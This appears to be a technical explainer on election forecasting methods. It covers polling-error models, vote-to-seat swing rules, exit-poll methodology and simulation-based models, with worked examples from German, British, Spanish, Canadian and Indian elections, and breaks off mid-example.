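When Stoetzer and colleagues checked early versions of their model against past elections, the forecasts were overconfident. The model had learned only from the current campaign's polls, which cannot show how far polls as a group tend to miss. The researchers therefore added a random error to each party's election-day share, based on how far polls had missed in the past. With this error included, the 95% ranges contained 94% of the results at the last four German elections. Those elections provide fewer than 30 party results, so this is only a rough check.

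A shared error limits how much a forecaster can learn from additional polls. Suppose each poll has an independent standard error of 1.5 points. The average of ten polls then has a standard error of 0.5 points, and the average of forty has one of 0.2. If all the polls also share an error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard errors rise to 2.1 and 2.0 points, so the thirty extra polls barely reduce the error.

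Han, Gelman and Vehtari (2026), in *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling*, describe how such an error enters The Economist's model of US presidential elections. The model covers two parties, so it needs only one log-ratio, the logarithm of the Democratic share divided by the Republican share. For a poll in one state, the expected log-ratio is the sum of

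- true opinion in the state that day,
- a polling error common to all polls in that state,
- effects of the firm, the interview method and the population it sampled,
- random noise for the individual poll.

The state errors have a prior centred on zero and are correlated, so polls can be wrong in the same direction in many states. Han and colleagues point out that the size of an error shared by all of one campaign's polls cannot be estimated from those polls. The forecaster has to assume a plausible size. Because the prior is centred on zero, including these errors mainly widens the forecast without favouring either party.

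With several parties, the model needs an error for each log-ratio and has to specify how these errors are related. If polls overstate one party, they must understate at least one other. In the simulations for *Who will succeed Angela Merkel?*, The Economist's forecast of the 2021 German election, the CDU/CSU tended to lose more than the FDP when the Greens did better than expected.

### New parties

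A model based on past results is of little use for forecasting the vote of a party that has none. At the Spanish election of December 2015, the left-wing Podemos and the liberal Ciudadanos won 69 and 40 of the 350 seats. Neither had held a seat in the previous parliament, and Podemos had not existed at the previous election. Garcia Montalvo and colleagues also found that the new competition had disrupted the old parties' stable pattern of strong and weak provinces, which made past results less useful for forecasting their votes too.

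They replaced past results with a pre-election survey of 17,452 people by CIS, a state research centre. The survey showed how party choice varied with province, age, education and other characteristics. They used these relationships to simulate many possible elections, province by province, and added up the national vote in each. They then weighted each simulated election by how probable the published polls would be if its national result were true. A simulated election in which Podemos did far worse than in the polls received almost no weight.

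Polls largely determined the national shares, and the survey-based model contributed about 35%. The seat forecasts for the Popular Party, the Socialists and Podemos were close to the results, but Ciudadanos won fewer seats than in nearly all the simulations. A new party has no record of past polling errors, so a forecaster cannot know whether polls tend to overstate its support.

The German fundamentals model sets a new party's previous vote share to zero. Nearly all the information about the party therefore comes from early polls, through a regression fitted mainly to data from established parties.

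### German forecasts in 2025 and 2026

*The Zweitstimme Forecast for the German Federal Election 2025* (Erfort, Stoetzer and colleagues, 2025) applied the model to the election of 23 February 2025. The project is named after the second vote on a German ballot, which voters cast for a party. One party, BSW, was new, founded in 2024 by the former Left politician Sahra Wagenknecht. The table compares the forecast of 30 January with the results. The BSW result comes from the federal returning officer's final tables (Bundeswahlleiterin, *Bundestagswahl 2025, Arbeitstabellen*), and the other results come from Forschungsgruppe Wahlen's *Bundestagswahl 23. Februar 2025* (2025).

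| Party | Forecast, % | 5/6 range | Result, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 29.2 | 24.0–34.7 | 28.5 |
| AfD | 20.4 | 16.1–24.8 | 20.8 |
| SPD | 16.2 | 12.7–19.8 | 16.4 |
| Greens | 13.3 | 10.3–16.4 | 11.6 |
| BSW | 6.1 | 3.1–9.7 | 4.98 |
| FDP | 4.2 | 3.1–5.4 | 4.3 |
| Left | 4.1 | up to 5.3 | 8.8 |

The RMSE for these seven parties was 2.0 points, which is good for a forecast made more than three weeks ahead. Erfort and colleagues report that the model's RMSE at past elections was about 2.9 points a month before the vote and fell to 1.8 over the final month. BSW's result fell within its forecast range, which was nearly three times as wide as the FDP's. The forecast error of about one point for BSW still mattered, because a German party normally needs 5% of the vote to enter parliament.

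The Left accounts for most of the error. The RMSE for the other six parties alone is 0.9 points. The Left's support rose quickly in February, but the steps of a random walk average zero, so the forecast stays near the latest level of support, adjusted towards the fundamentals, and does not extend the rise. Erfort and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which had already led them to miss the SPD's late surge in 2021, and suggest adding a term for recent trends. In the Spanish polls, Garcia Montalvo and colleagues found that extending the trend usually came closer to the result than averaging did. But a trend term can also extend an apparent change that comes only from a few unusual polls.

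The researchers have since extended the method to state elections, which have fewer polls. *An election forecasting model for subnational elections* (Stoetzer, Erfort and colleagues, 2025) tested it on German state elections from 1990 to 2024, with forecasts made two months, two weeks and two days ahead. Before the September 2026 elections in Saxony-Anhalt, Berlin and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, the project updated its forecasts automatically with every new poll, according to *Continuously updated forecasts for three upcoming German state elections*, an announcement by MZES, a research centre in Mannheim. The project also publishes estimates of current support, separately from its election-day forecasts.

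The *Zweitstimme Forecast API*, a public data service, offers about 4,000 posterior draws for download for each state with an active forecast. The draws are more useful than a table of averages and ranges because they preserve how the parties' vote shares vary together. A table like the one for 2025 gives separate ranges for BSW and the FDP, but readers need the draws to calculate how often both parties pass 5% in the same election.

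## How do national vote shares become seats in single-member districts?

A polling model produces thousands of possible sets of national vote shares, and the forecaster has to turn each set into a winner in every district. Most methods start from the previous election, which shows where each party was strong, and estimate how much each district has changed since then.

### Uniform and proportional swing

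Suppose a party won a share N of the national vote at the last election, and the forecaster now expects it to win N′. In a district where it won a share s last time, its new share is

- s + (N′ − N) under uniform swing,
- s × N′/N under proportional swing.

If a party falls from 40% to 24% nationally, then in every district uniform swing subtracts 16 points from its previous share, while proportional swing subtracts two-fifths of that share.

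| Previous share, % | Uniform swing, % | Proportional swing, % |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 44 | 36 |
| 40 | 24 | 24 |
| 20 | 4 | 12 |
| 10 | −6 | 6 |

Uniform swing predicts smaller losses in a declining party's strongholds than proportional swing does, so the party usually keeps more seats in the forecast. The choice of rule hardly matters after a small change. If the party fell only from 40% to 38% nationally, its predicted share in the 60% district would be 58% under uniform swing and 57% under proportional swing. After a collapse, the choice can change the forecast in many seats, and British forecasters disagreed about which rule to use in 2024.

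Uniform swing fails in the last row because it predicts an impossible −6% of the vote. A forecaster can replace negative shares with zero, but the party's district votes then add up to more than its national share unless its share elsewhere falls by more than 16 points. Proportional swing never produces a negative share, but it can take a rising party above 100%. It also scales each party separately, so the shares in a district may not add up to 100%. Under uniform swing they always do, because the parties' national gains and losses cancel out.

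Proportional swing may seem more natural than uniform swing because, as Lib Dem Voice's *Back to Swing* (2010) points out, one would expect a party to lose the most votes where it has the most to lose. If a party loses 5 points everywhere, it loses a twelfth of its supporters where it had 60% of the vote, but a quarter where it had 20%. Uniform swing can therefore hold only if supporters are more likely to leave a party where it is weak.

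Hanretty and colleagues used a compromise for their 2015 forecast:

new share = F(F⁻¹(old share) + x)

F is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a share between 0 and 1, and F⁻¹ reverses the conversion. For each party, the computer finds the x that makes the district votes add up to the national forecast. For example, if a party has 60, 40 and 20% in three equal districts and falls from 40% to 24% nationally, a logistic curve gives it about 40, 23 and 10%. The researchers chose a curve that is almost straight except near the ends, so it works like uniform swing in most districts but never produces a negative share.

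British commentators also use "swing" for a single figure that compares two parties. The glossary of the University of Warwick's guide to exit polls defines it as the average of one party's gain and the other's loss. If party A falls from 40% to 24% and party B rises from 30% to 42%, the swing from A to B is 14 points. This figure is not enough to forecast seats with three or more parties, because it doesn't show how the other parties' vote shares changed.

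### Moving voters between parties

Transition models keep each district's vote shares adding up to 100% by moving voters from parties that are losing support to parties that are gaining it. Martin Baxter's forecasting site Electoral Calculus first used a transition model and later introduced a "strong transition model", according to the site's Wikipedia article.

In the basic rule, each losing party loses the same fraction of its vote in every district, as under proportional swing. The gaining parties divide those votes in proportion to their national gains. Suppose A falls from 40% to 24% nationally, while B rises from 30% to 42% and C from 30% to 34%. A loses two-fifths of its vote in every district, and B receives three-quarters of those votes because it made 12 of the 16 points of national gains.

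The table applies the rules to one of A's strongholds. Proportional swing gives 36, 35 and 17%, which add up to 88%, so the table shows these shares rescaled to total 100%.

| Rule | A, % | B, % | C, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous result | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| Uniform swing | 44 | 37 | 19 |
| Proportional swing, rescaled | 40.9 | 39.8 | 19.3 |
| Basic transition model | 36 | 43 | 21 |

Party A holds the district comfortably under uniform swing, holds it narrowly under proportional swing and loses it under the transition model. After rescaling, the district forecasts no longer add up to the national forecast, so the forecasting software UK-Elect repeats the adjustment until they do.

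The strong transition model divides a party's voters into committed supporters and others who switch more easily. When a party loses support, the mathematician Clinton Boys explains, it loses the less committed voters first. Boys reports that another forecasting site, May2015, put the committed group at 20%, but he says its true size is unknown and difficult to estimate.

Dividing a party's supporters into committed and uncommitted voters changes the forecast only if the committed fraction varies by district. If the fraction is the same everywhere, the party still loses votes in proportion to its local share until only committed supporters are left. Suppose instead that the first 20 points of a party's share in any district come from uncommitted voters and the rest from committed ones. If 80% of the uncommitted voters leave, the party loses 16 points wherever it had at least 20%, as under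 uniform swing. Where it had 10%, it falls to 2%, whereas uniform swing would give −6%. Such a model can therefore predict smaller losses in a party's strongholds than proportional swing would, without producing negative shares elsewhere.

Some evidence supports the basic rule. *How we forecast 650 constituencies*, the methods page of an anonymous British forecasting site, reports that the rule reduced the average error in district vote shares at the 2024 election by one percentage point compared with uniform swing. But Labour and the Conservatives had very different fortunes that year, and one election cannot show which rule will work best at the next. UK-Elect warns that proportional methods can forecast the loss of most Liberal Democrat seats whenever the party's national vote declines. It suggests protecting the party's forecast vote in districts where it is already strong.

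### Uniform swing with the correct national result

A seat forecast may be wrong because of errors in the polls or in the method that converts votes into seats. Researchers can test the conversion alone by applying uniform swing with the parties' actual national vote shares instead of polls.

In *MRP*, a set of slides for the British Polling Council, Lauderdale did this for the 2017 and 2019 elections, with separate swings for England, Scotland and Wales. He compared the results with the final forecasts from the MRP model he had helped build for the polling company YouGov.

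| Districts called correctly, out of 632 | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform swing, correct national swings | 580 | 585 |
| YouGov's MRP forecast | 587 | 590 |

Uniform swing had a large advantage in this comparison because YouGov had to forecast the national result. YouGov's MRP model overestimated the Conservative lead over Labour by 1.0 point in 2017 and underestimated it by 3.1 points in 2019. It still predicted more district winners correctly than uniform swing in both elections, so it must have captured local changes that uniform swing missed. In Cities of London and Westminster, for example, the Liberal Democrats rose from 11% in 2017 to 31% in 2019, and the model predicted 32%.

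The difference between the methods is small, but it is larger as a proportion of the mistakes, which fell from 52 districts to 45 in 2017 and from 47 to 42 in 2019. The model's 2019 seat total for the Conservatives was still well below the result, at 339 seats, 26 fewer than they won.

Errors in vote shares show the limits of uniform swing more clearly. For the 2015 election, Hanretty and colleagues found that uniform swing with the correct national results had an RMSE of 3.84 points per party and district. Their own district estimates, adjusted to the same national results, had an RMSE of 2.62. Both the new swing formula and the use of local polls and other district data contributed to the improvement. Even with a perfect national forecast, either method would have been unreliable at predicting the winner in districts where the lead was only a few points.

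### From projected leads to probabilities

The simplest seat forecast gives each district to the party with the highest projected share. This treats projected leads of 1 point and 30 points as equally safe. The resulting mistakes cancel out only if a party has about as many narrow projected wins as narrow projected defeats.

A better method adds an error to each projection:

actual lead = projected lead + district error

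If the error in the projected lead has a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ, the projected leader of a two-party contest wins with probability Φ(projected lead/τ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With τ at 5 points, a lead of 2 points gives a 66% chance of winning and a lead of 10 points gives 98%. A party's expected number of seats is the sum of its probabilities of winning each district.

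Most British districts have more than two serious candidates. John Curtice, a political scientist, and David Firth, a statistician, devised a formula for any number of parties while working on the British broadcasters' exit poll, the subject of Curtice and Firth (2008), in *Exit polling in a cold climate*. Each party in a district first gets a weight:

weight = exp(−(points behind the leader/σ)^λ)

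Each party's probability of winning is its weight divided by the sum of the weights in the district. The leader is 0 points behind, so its weight is always 1. A larger σ makes the result less certain for a given lead, and λ controls how quickly a party's chances shrink as it falls further behind. Curtice and Firth chose σ = 4 and λ = 1.5 after trying different values on the 2001 results. *Predictable and unpredictable changes in party support* (Fisher, 2013) reports that these values also gave well-calibrated probabilities in 2005 and 2010, meaning that parties won about as often as the probabilities implied.

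In a district with projected shares of 36, 34 and 30%, the weights are 1, 0.70 and 0.16, which give win probabilities of 54, 38 and 9%. The third party is only 6 points behind, so it still has a chance.

The table applies the formula to an invented country with two parties and 100 districts.

| Number of districts | A's projected lead, points | Seats if the projected leader always wins | A's chance in each district | A's expected seats |
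|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 40 | 100% | 40.0 |
| 20 | 2 | 20 | 59% | 11.7 |
| 10 | −5 | 0 | 20% | 2.0 |
| 30 | −20 | 0 | 0% | 0.0 |
| 100 | | 60 | | 53.7 |

Counting projected winners gives A 60 seats, about six too many on average, because A has more narrow leads than narrow deficits. The count is also unstable. If A's lead fell by 3 points everywhere, the count would drop from 60 seats to 40, while the expected total would drop only from 53.7 to 49.9. The error can be even larger for a small party. If it trails by 3 points in 50 two-way contests, the count gives it no seats, although the formula gives it 17 on average.

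The sum is the expected total whether or not the district errors are independent, but the range around it depends on how the errors are correlated. If they were independent, A's total would have a standard deviation of only 2.5 seats. Errors shared by many districts make the range wider.

The national vote shares are uncertain too. A forecaster who has posterior draws of the shares can apply the swing and the district errors to each draw. Fisher used a shortcut in October 2013, 19 months before the next election. He expected the Conservatives to win 39.9% of the vote and Labour 32.2%, and used uniform swing and the Curtice-Firth formula to convert these shares into 333 and 270 seats. He then recalculated the seats for an unusually good and an unusually bad Conservative result, with Labour moving the other way and the Liberal Democrats unchanged. The Conservatives won 468 seats in the good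 case and 216 in the bad one.

If this is a 95% range from a normal distribution, the standard deviation is a quarter of the range's width, or 63 seats. That gave the Conservatives a 54% chance of winning the 326 seats needed for a majority. The probability that no party would win a majority was 28%. Fisher noted that ordinary uniform swing would have given similar seat totals. Long before an election, uncertainty about the national vote therefore affects the seat forecast far more than the choice between the two methods.

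Forecasts need testing on their district probabilities as well as their seat totals. In 2015, Hanretty and colleagues' model and the betting markets each predicted the winner correctly in 570 of the 632 districts, but the markets had the better Brier score (0.145 against 0.151). Hanretty and colleagues concluded that their model's main weakness at district level was overconfidence.

### The British broadcasters' exit poll

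The exit poll also adds up probabilities, but it uses better information about how districts have changed, because its interviewers question people who have just voted. The BBC, ITV and Sky announce its seat forecast at 10pm, when voting ends.

British officials do not publish results for individual polling stations, so researchers cannot use past results to choose a representative set of stations. About one in six voters whom interviewers approach refuses to answer, according to Curtice and Firth, and others vote by post. Pollsters therefore measured changes in support by returning to the same polling stations at each election.

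Suppose a party wins 50% at one polling station but only 40% in the district. If its share at the station rises to 55% at the next exit poll, the researchers estimate that it has also gained 5 points in the district and now has 45%. The station does not have to be typical of the district, as long as the difference between them stays the same. A constant bias from refusals or postal votes also cancels out. Changes in support vary less from place to place than levels of support do, so a few stations give a more precise estimate of the change than of the level. Bias that changes between elections does not cancel out, so in 2005 the team also collected postal voters' intentions before election day and used interviewers' guesses about how people who refused had voted.

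Curtice, Fisher and colleagues (2017), in *Surprise, surprise! (again)*, describe the poll of June 2017. Interviewers questioned about 30,000 people at 144 of the country's 40,000 or so polling stations, 141 of which had been part of the 2015 poll. Each voter filled in a mock ballot paper and put it in a box. The researchers then made the forecast in four steps:

1. They fitted regressions that relate changes in party support to the characteristics of a district.
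2. They used the regressions to predict each party's share in almost every British district.
3. They converted the shares into probabilities of winning.
4. They added up the probabilities to get each party's seats.

The regressions allow for swings that are not uniform. One predicted how votes divided between Labour and the Conservatives. It included separate terms for England, Scotland and Wales, and for districts that Labour had won in 2015 but where most voters had supported leaving the European Union in the 2016 referendum. The Conservatives did relatively well in those districts and in districts where they had narrowly beaten Labour in 2015, and badly where more than a quarter of residents had degrees.

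If the researchers had assumed the same changes everywhere, they would have predicted 300 Conservative seats. With regressions that modelled local differences, they predicted 314, and the party won 318. Both forecasts used the same interviews, so the 14-seat improvement came entirely from modelling those differences.

The researchers also estimated how much the forecast might have differed with another sample. They repeatedly drew new vote shares for the polling stations from their posterior distributions, simulated new interviews and recalculated the forecast. The 95% range was 297 to 330 Conservative seats. Because this included a majority, the broadcasters' headline was "Conservatives largest party" rather than "Hung Parliament". The simulations all used the same regressions, so the range does not account for the risk of having chosen the wrong ones.

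In 2005 the exit poll predicted Labour's 356 seats exactly, using only 120 polling stations, according to Ipsos' *MORI's Polling Performance In The 2005 Election*. In 2010 it also predicted the Conservatives' 307 seats exactly. It underestimated them by 15 seats in 2015, and its error was 3 seats in 2019. Firth (2019) argues that the exact predictions owed as much to luck as to statistics, and that errors of 5 to 15 seats for the main parties should be normal.

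### The spread of votes over districts

Forecasters need to know how large the district errors are and how they are distributed. Katz and King (1999), in *A Statistical Model for Multiparty Electoral Data*, estimated both from English election results between 1955 and 1992, with 455 to 522 districts per election. They studied the Conservatives, Labour and the Liberals, including the Liberals' alliance with the Social Democrats in the 1980s.

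The model uses log-ratios, like the polling models for national shares. For party j in district i, with party J as the baseline, its equations are

- Yᵢⱼ = ln(Vᵢⱼ/VᵢJ)
- Yᵢ ~ multivariate t(μᵢ, Σ, ν)
- μᵢⱼ = Xᵢⱼβⱼ

V is a party's vote share. The centre μ of each district's distribution depends on the district's characteristics X, here the log-ratios at the previous election and whether a sitting member is standing again. The coefficients β measure the effects of these characteristics. The matrix Σ describes how widely the results spread and how the parties' log-ratios vary together.

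If the centre is the previous log-ratio plus a constant, the model becomes another swing rule. For example, it multiplies the ratio of Conservative to Labour votes by the same factor in every district, apart from the random error.

The parameter ν determines how common extreme results are. When it is large, the t distribution is almost normal. When it is small, more districts lie either close to the centre or very far from it. With ν = 4, for example, a single log-ratio lies more than three standard deviations from the centre in about 1.3% of districts, compared with 0.3% under a normal distribution. In 500 districts, that is about seven instead of one or two.

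The English results fitted the t distribution much better than the normal distribution. For 1970, Katz and King drew the region that should contain half the districts under each distribution. The normal region contained about two-thirds of them, and the t region contained 48.5%. Most English districts had similar results, but a minority were very different. A forecaster who assumes normal errors will therefore be too uncertain about typical districts and too confident about unusual ones. The 1970 comparison used no information about individual districts, but Katz and King report that adding such information usually did not make the normal distribution fit.

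A party has no log-ratio in a district where it did not stand, so Katz and King estimate the "effective vote", the result if all the parties had stood. They assume that the absent party would have received fewer votes than any party that did stand. If only the Conservatives and Labour stood, for example, the Liberals' effective share must be below one-third. For such a district, the model uses only the probability that the missing party would have come last, not the exact shares, because another candidate could have taken votes unevenly from the two parties. The assumption that the missing party would have come last is reasonable where parties stay out of hopeless contests, but it fails where a party with a good chance withdraws as part of a pact.

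Katz and King used the model to measure how many votes a party gains when its sitting member stands again instead of a new candidate. The average gains were about half a point for the Conservatives, 1 point for Labour and 3 points for the Liberals. They found no growth in these effects, although earlier researchers had believed they were growing and had put Labour's advantage as high as 7.8 points. When a member retires, a forecaster can use these estimates to adjust a swing projection. The adjustment is largest for the Liberals.

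To predict a district's result, the computer draws the model's coefficients from their estimated distribution, then draws log-ratios from the t distribution and converts them into vote shares. Katz and King simulated 500 results for 1987 in a district without a sitting member, where the parties had received their average 1983 shares of 46, 28 and 26%. The Conservatives won most of the simulations. But Katz and King had estimated the coefficients, including the national change since 1983, from the 1987 results themselves. Before an election, a forecaster would have to estimate that change from polls.

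### How seats respond to votes

Linzer (2012), in *The Relationship between Seats and Votes in Multiparty Systems*, asked how many seats a party gains or loses when its national vote changes slightly. The answer is its swing ratio:

swing ratio = (expected seat share at V + 1 point − expected seat share at V − 1 point) / 2 points

V is the party's actual vote share. A ratio of 2 means that an extra 1% of the vote gains a party roughly 2% of the seats. In a parliament of 650, that is 13 seats, so even a small polling error can matter.

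Linzer's method needs the district results of only one election. It describes the log-ratios and the number of votes per district as a mixture of normal distributions:

f(Y) = Σ πᵣ · Normal(Y; μᵣ, Σᵣ)

Each component r has its own centre μᵣ, spread Σᵣ and weight πᵣ. The components can capture groups of districts with very different results, although Linzer does not treat them as real types of district. When the parties standing vary by district, he fits a separate mixture for each set of parties, so he does not have to guess how an absent party would have done.

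His main example is the Canadian election of 1979. The Progressive Conservatives, Liberals and New Democrats stood in all 282 districts, and Social Credit also stood in 103 of them. Linzer fitted two components to those 103 districts and two to the other 179. He then simulated 50,000 elections:

1. Draw a component according to its weight.
2. Draw a district's size and log-ratios from that component, and convert the log-ratios into vote shares.
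3. Repeat until there are 179 districts with three parties and 103 with four.
4. Add up each party's national vote and count the districts it won.

Linzer calculated each party's swing ratio by comparing its average seat share in simulated elections where its vote was about 1 point above the actual result with its average seat share in those where it was about 1 point below. The ratios were about 2 for the Progressive Conservatives and the Liberals, 1.8 for the New Democrats and 0.7 for Social Credit. Even at a fixed national vote share, the 95% range for each of the two largest parties extended about 10 seats either side of the average, because the same number of votes could be spread differently across districts.

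Geography gave the Progressive Conservatives an advantage. They won 48% of the seats with 36% of the vote, while the Liberals won 40% of the seats with 40% of the vote. Linzer estimated that the Progressive Conservatives needed 37% of the vote for a majority of seats, and the Liberals almost 46%, partly because so many Liberal voters lived in Quebec.

When applied to other countries, the method gave ratios that varied by party and period. In Britain, the Conservatives' ratio was 0.6 to 1.0 higher than Labour's at every election from 1974 to 1997, so the same change in votes changed the Conservatives' seat count more than Labour's. In Botswana's 2004 election, the governing party won 77% of the seats with 52% of the vote and had a ratio of 2.4. Linzer estimated that it would have won only 58% of the seats if the two main opposition groups had merged and kept all their voters.

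The computer draws new districts for each simulated election, so the simulations do not forecast results in named districts. They also use differences between places in one election to infer how votes might change over time. Canada's next election, in 1980, shows the weakness of this assumption. The Progressive Conservatives lost about 0.8 points for each point the Liberals gained, matching the average in the simulations. But in the simulations, a Liberal gain also usually came with a small loss for the New Democrats and a gain for Social Credit, which was strong in the same province as the Liberals. In the actual election, the New Democrats gained 2 points, and Social Credit lost 0.7 points for each point the Liberals gained. Linzer counts both changes as consistent with the model because they fell within its wide range of possible outcomes.

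## Can simulated elections show which results fit a survey?

Linzer's simulations start from the district results of a past election. Other simulations generate the districts from only the national vote shares and a rule for how strongly voters cluster. A forecaster can then simulate a survey of each simulated election and keep the elections whose surveys resemble the real one. Mitra built the election models in *Electoral David vs Goliath* (2020), and Mitra and Dey added the surveys three years later.

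### Voters who copy one another

Mitra's district polarization model fills each district one voter at a time. With probability γ, a new voter copies a random earlier voter in the same district. Otherwise the voter picks a party at random according to the national vote shares. The chance that the next voter supports a given party is therefore

γ × (party's share of the district's votes so far) + (1 − γ) × (party's national share)

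Suppose the national shares are 40% for A, 35% for B and 25% for C, γ is 0.9, and the first ten voters in a district have split 5–3–2. The eleventh votes for A with probability 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 40%, or 49%. Copying creates strongholds because a district whose first voters happen to favour B tends to keep favouring B. Once a party has received its national total, the computer removes it from the choices, which keeps the national shares fixed.

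The formula above follows *Dirichlet-Swing* (Mitra, 2026). The earlier papers print the number of local votes instead of the local share, and that number would soon make the national term negligible.

Mitra simulated elections with two parties, a million voters and 100 districts. The table shows the average results when the larger party had 60% of the vote.

| γ | Districts won by the larger party | Standard deviation of its share between districts, points |
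|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 96 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 72 | 16 |
| 0.99 | 60 | 30 |

The party averages 10 points above the 50% it needs to win a district. It wins every district if they differ by only a point or so, but if they differ by 30 points, it falls below 50% in many of them and its seat share drops to about its vote share.

Small changes in γ have large effects near the top of its range. For three parties at 40, 35 and 25%, Mitra's *Agent-based Simulation of District-based Elections* (2022) reports average results of 61–32–7 with γ at 0.8 and 47–34–19 with γ at 0.9. Repeated runs with the same γ had a standard deviation of only about 3 seats. If a forecaster is unsure of γ, the spread between these runs therefore greatly understates the uncertainty.

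The right value also depends on district size, because the early voters have less influence in larger districts. At γ = 0.9, multiplying the number of voters per district by ten reduces the spread by about a fifth.

The model can produce results ranging from one party winning every seat to roughly proportional seats. But every party's supporters cluster to the same degree in the model, so a party will rarely win more seats than a clearly more popular rival.

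*Multi-District Preference Modelling* (Pritchard and Wilson, 2017) describes an older model that also lets voters copy people in other districts. Each new voter does so with probability p and otherwise copies someone nearby. With two parties close to an even split and p = 0, an extra 1% of the vote gained a party about 1.5% of the seats. The gain rose to 2.6% at p = 0.1 and 4.8% at p = 0.2, because copying between districts makes them more alike. The cube law, an old rule of thumb for real two-party elections, puts the gain at 3%, so a little copying between districts makes the simulations look realistic.

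### Supporters who live together

In the party concentration model, each party has its own γ. The computer first draws a voter's party from the national vote shares, then assigns the voter to a district. With probability equal to that party's γ, it chooses a district in proportion to how many of the party's supporters already live there. Otherwise it picks a district at random. It adds no more voters to a district once that district is full.

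The table shows Mitra's average results for 100 districts and the same vote shares of 40, 35 and 25%. Parties whose supporters cluster have a γ of 0.99, and the others have a γ of 0.5.

| Parties whose supporters cluster | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 45 | 55 | 0 |
| B only | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| C only | 78 | 2 | 20 |
| A and B | 44 | 35 | 21 |
| B and C | 55 | 30 | 15 |

Party B can win a majority of seats or almost none, depending on where each party's supporters live, even if no voter changes party. When only A's supporters are clustered, A wins its strongholds by large margins, and B wins the other districts because it leads C in nearly all of them. When only C's supporters are clustered, A leads B almost everywhere outside C's strongholds, so B wins almost nothing.

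This was the only one of Mitra's models that could reproduce the 2016 US presidential election. Counting only the two main parties, the Democrats had 51% of the vote but won 22 of the 56 states and districts that award electoral votes. The model matched this with γ at 0.99 for the Democrats and 0.02 for the Republicans. However, it is harder to use because the forecaster needs a value of γ for every party.

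### Delhi's elections

Neither model has a formula for the probability of a particular result, so Mitra simulated elections with many different parameter values and kept the values that best reproduced the real seats, average vote shares and winning margins.

The table shows the results for Delhi, whose state assembly has 70 seats. Mitra fitted the parameters to each of the three state elections and used parameters from the state elections for the two national ones. Delhi has only seven seats in the national parliament, so the counts for the national elections show how many of the 70 state districts each party led in.

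| Election | Votes A–B–C, % | Polarization model | Concentration model | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, state | 30–33–25 | 25–35–10 | 27–34–9 | 28–34–8 |
| 2015, state | 54–32–10 | 68–2–0 | 67–3–0 | 67–3–0 |
| 2020, state | 54–39–5 | 60–10–0 | 62–8–0 | 62–8–0 |
| 2014, national | 33–46–15 | 10–60–0 | 8–62–0 | 10–60–0 |
| 2019, national | 18–56–23 | 1–68–1 | 0–70–0 | 0–65–5 |

The close match for the state elections is weak evidence, because a model with one to three adjustable parameters had to reproduce only three seat totals and a few averages. But the polarization model's fitted γ stayed within a narrow range, from 0.86 to 0.89.

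The national elections are a harder test, which the models passed in 2014 but not in 2019. In 2019, both models were close on the largest party, but party C led in five districts with 23% of the vote and the models predicted it would lead in one or none. The 2014 success was not a forecast, because Mitra supplied the true vote shares and used parameters from 2015 and 2020.

A third model, in which communities of voters vote as blocks, fitted the state elections slightly better but is too unstable for forecasting. Its seat totals typically had a standard deviation of 8 to 10 seats in 100 between runs with the same parameters.

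### Working back from a survey

Mitra and Dey calculate the probability of each possible result, given what a survey found. They call the result X, which consists of the parties' vote shares X₁ and seat shares X₂. The survey's estimates of both make up Y. A complete election, with every party's votes in every district, is Z. The posterior distribution is

p(X | Y) ∝ g(X₁) · ∫ q(Y | Z) · f(X₂ | Z) · h(Z | X₁) dZ

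The parts of the formula are

- g(X₁), the prior for the vote shares, a Dirichlet distribution that may reflect past elections,
- h(Z | X₁), the probability that the election model spreads those votes over the districts as in Z,
- f(X₂ | Z), which is 1 if election Z gives the seat shares X₂ and 0 if it does not,
- q(Y | Z), the probability that a survey of election Z would give the estimates Y.

The integral covers every possible way of spreading the votes over the districts, which is far too many to calculate. The computer instead draws M elections Z₁, Z₂, … from the election model and takes an average:

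p(X | Y) ∝ g(X₁) · (1/M) · Σ q(Y | Zᵢ) · f(X₂ | Zᵢ)

Mitra and Dey used 200 elections for each possible result they examined. With 100 districts, even the most likely seat split occurs in only a few per cent of simulated elections. If f requires an exact match, only a few of the 200 elections contribute to the average.

The formula has no prior for γ, so the forecaster has to choose a value. The posterior does not include uncertainty about that value.

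Each simulated survey samples some districts at random, then the same number of randomly chosen voters in each. A party's estimated vote share is its share of the pooled answers. Its estimated seat share is the fraction of surveyed districts where it leads among respondents.

There is no simple formula for q, so Mitra and Dey use a synthetic likelihood, an approximation built from simulations. They simulate 100 surveys of the same election, fit one Dirichlet distribution to the vote estimates and another to the seat estimates, and multiply the two densities at the real survey's figures:

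q(Y | Z) = Dirichlet(Y₁; α(Z)) · Dirichlet(Y₂; β(Z))

Here α(Z) and β(Z) are the fitted parameters. Suppose the simulated surveys of one election centre on vote shares of 40, 35 and 25%, with a standard error of 1 point for party A. The fitted parameters would be about 960, 840 and 600. If the real survey found 41, 34 and 25%, the density there would be about half the maximum, so the election would remain plausible. If it found 44, 32 and 24%, the density would be about 1/4,000 of the maximum, and the election would get almost no weight.

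A survey's errors in votes and in seats are not independent, because both estimates come from the same respondents. A sample with too many of A's supporters will usually also overstate the number of districts where A leads. Multiplying the densities treats the errors as independent, so it counts some of the evidence twice. The Dirichlet density also fails when a party leads in none of the surveyed districts, because it contains a power of each share and that party's share is then zero.

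### One simulated draw

Calculating the posterior for a single possible result took about five minutes on an ordinary computer. To find the distribution of one party's votes or seats, Mitra and Dey propose a simpler accept-or-reject method:

1. Draw national vote shares from the prior.
2. Simulate a complete election with those shares.
3. Count the seats.
4. Simulate a survey of the election.
5. If the simulated survey is close enough to the real one, keep the vote and seat shares. If not, discard them.
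6. Repeat until there are enough accepted results.

Suppose a real survey of a country with five equal districts puts parties A, B and C at 42, 33 and 25%, with A leading in three districts and B and C in one each. The computer draws national shares of 41, 34 and 25% from the prior and simulates the election below. It then simulates a survey of 200 voters in each district.

| District | Simulated result, % | Simulated survey, respondents |
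|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55–25–20 | 112–49–39 |
| 2 | 46–30–24 | 90–61–49 |
| 3 | 30–48–22 | 61–95–44 |
| 4 | 38–40–22 | 80–76–44 |
| 5 | 36–27–37 | 70–56–74 |

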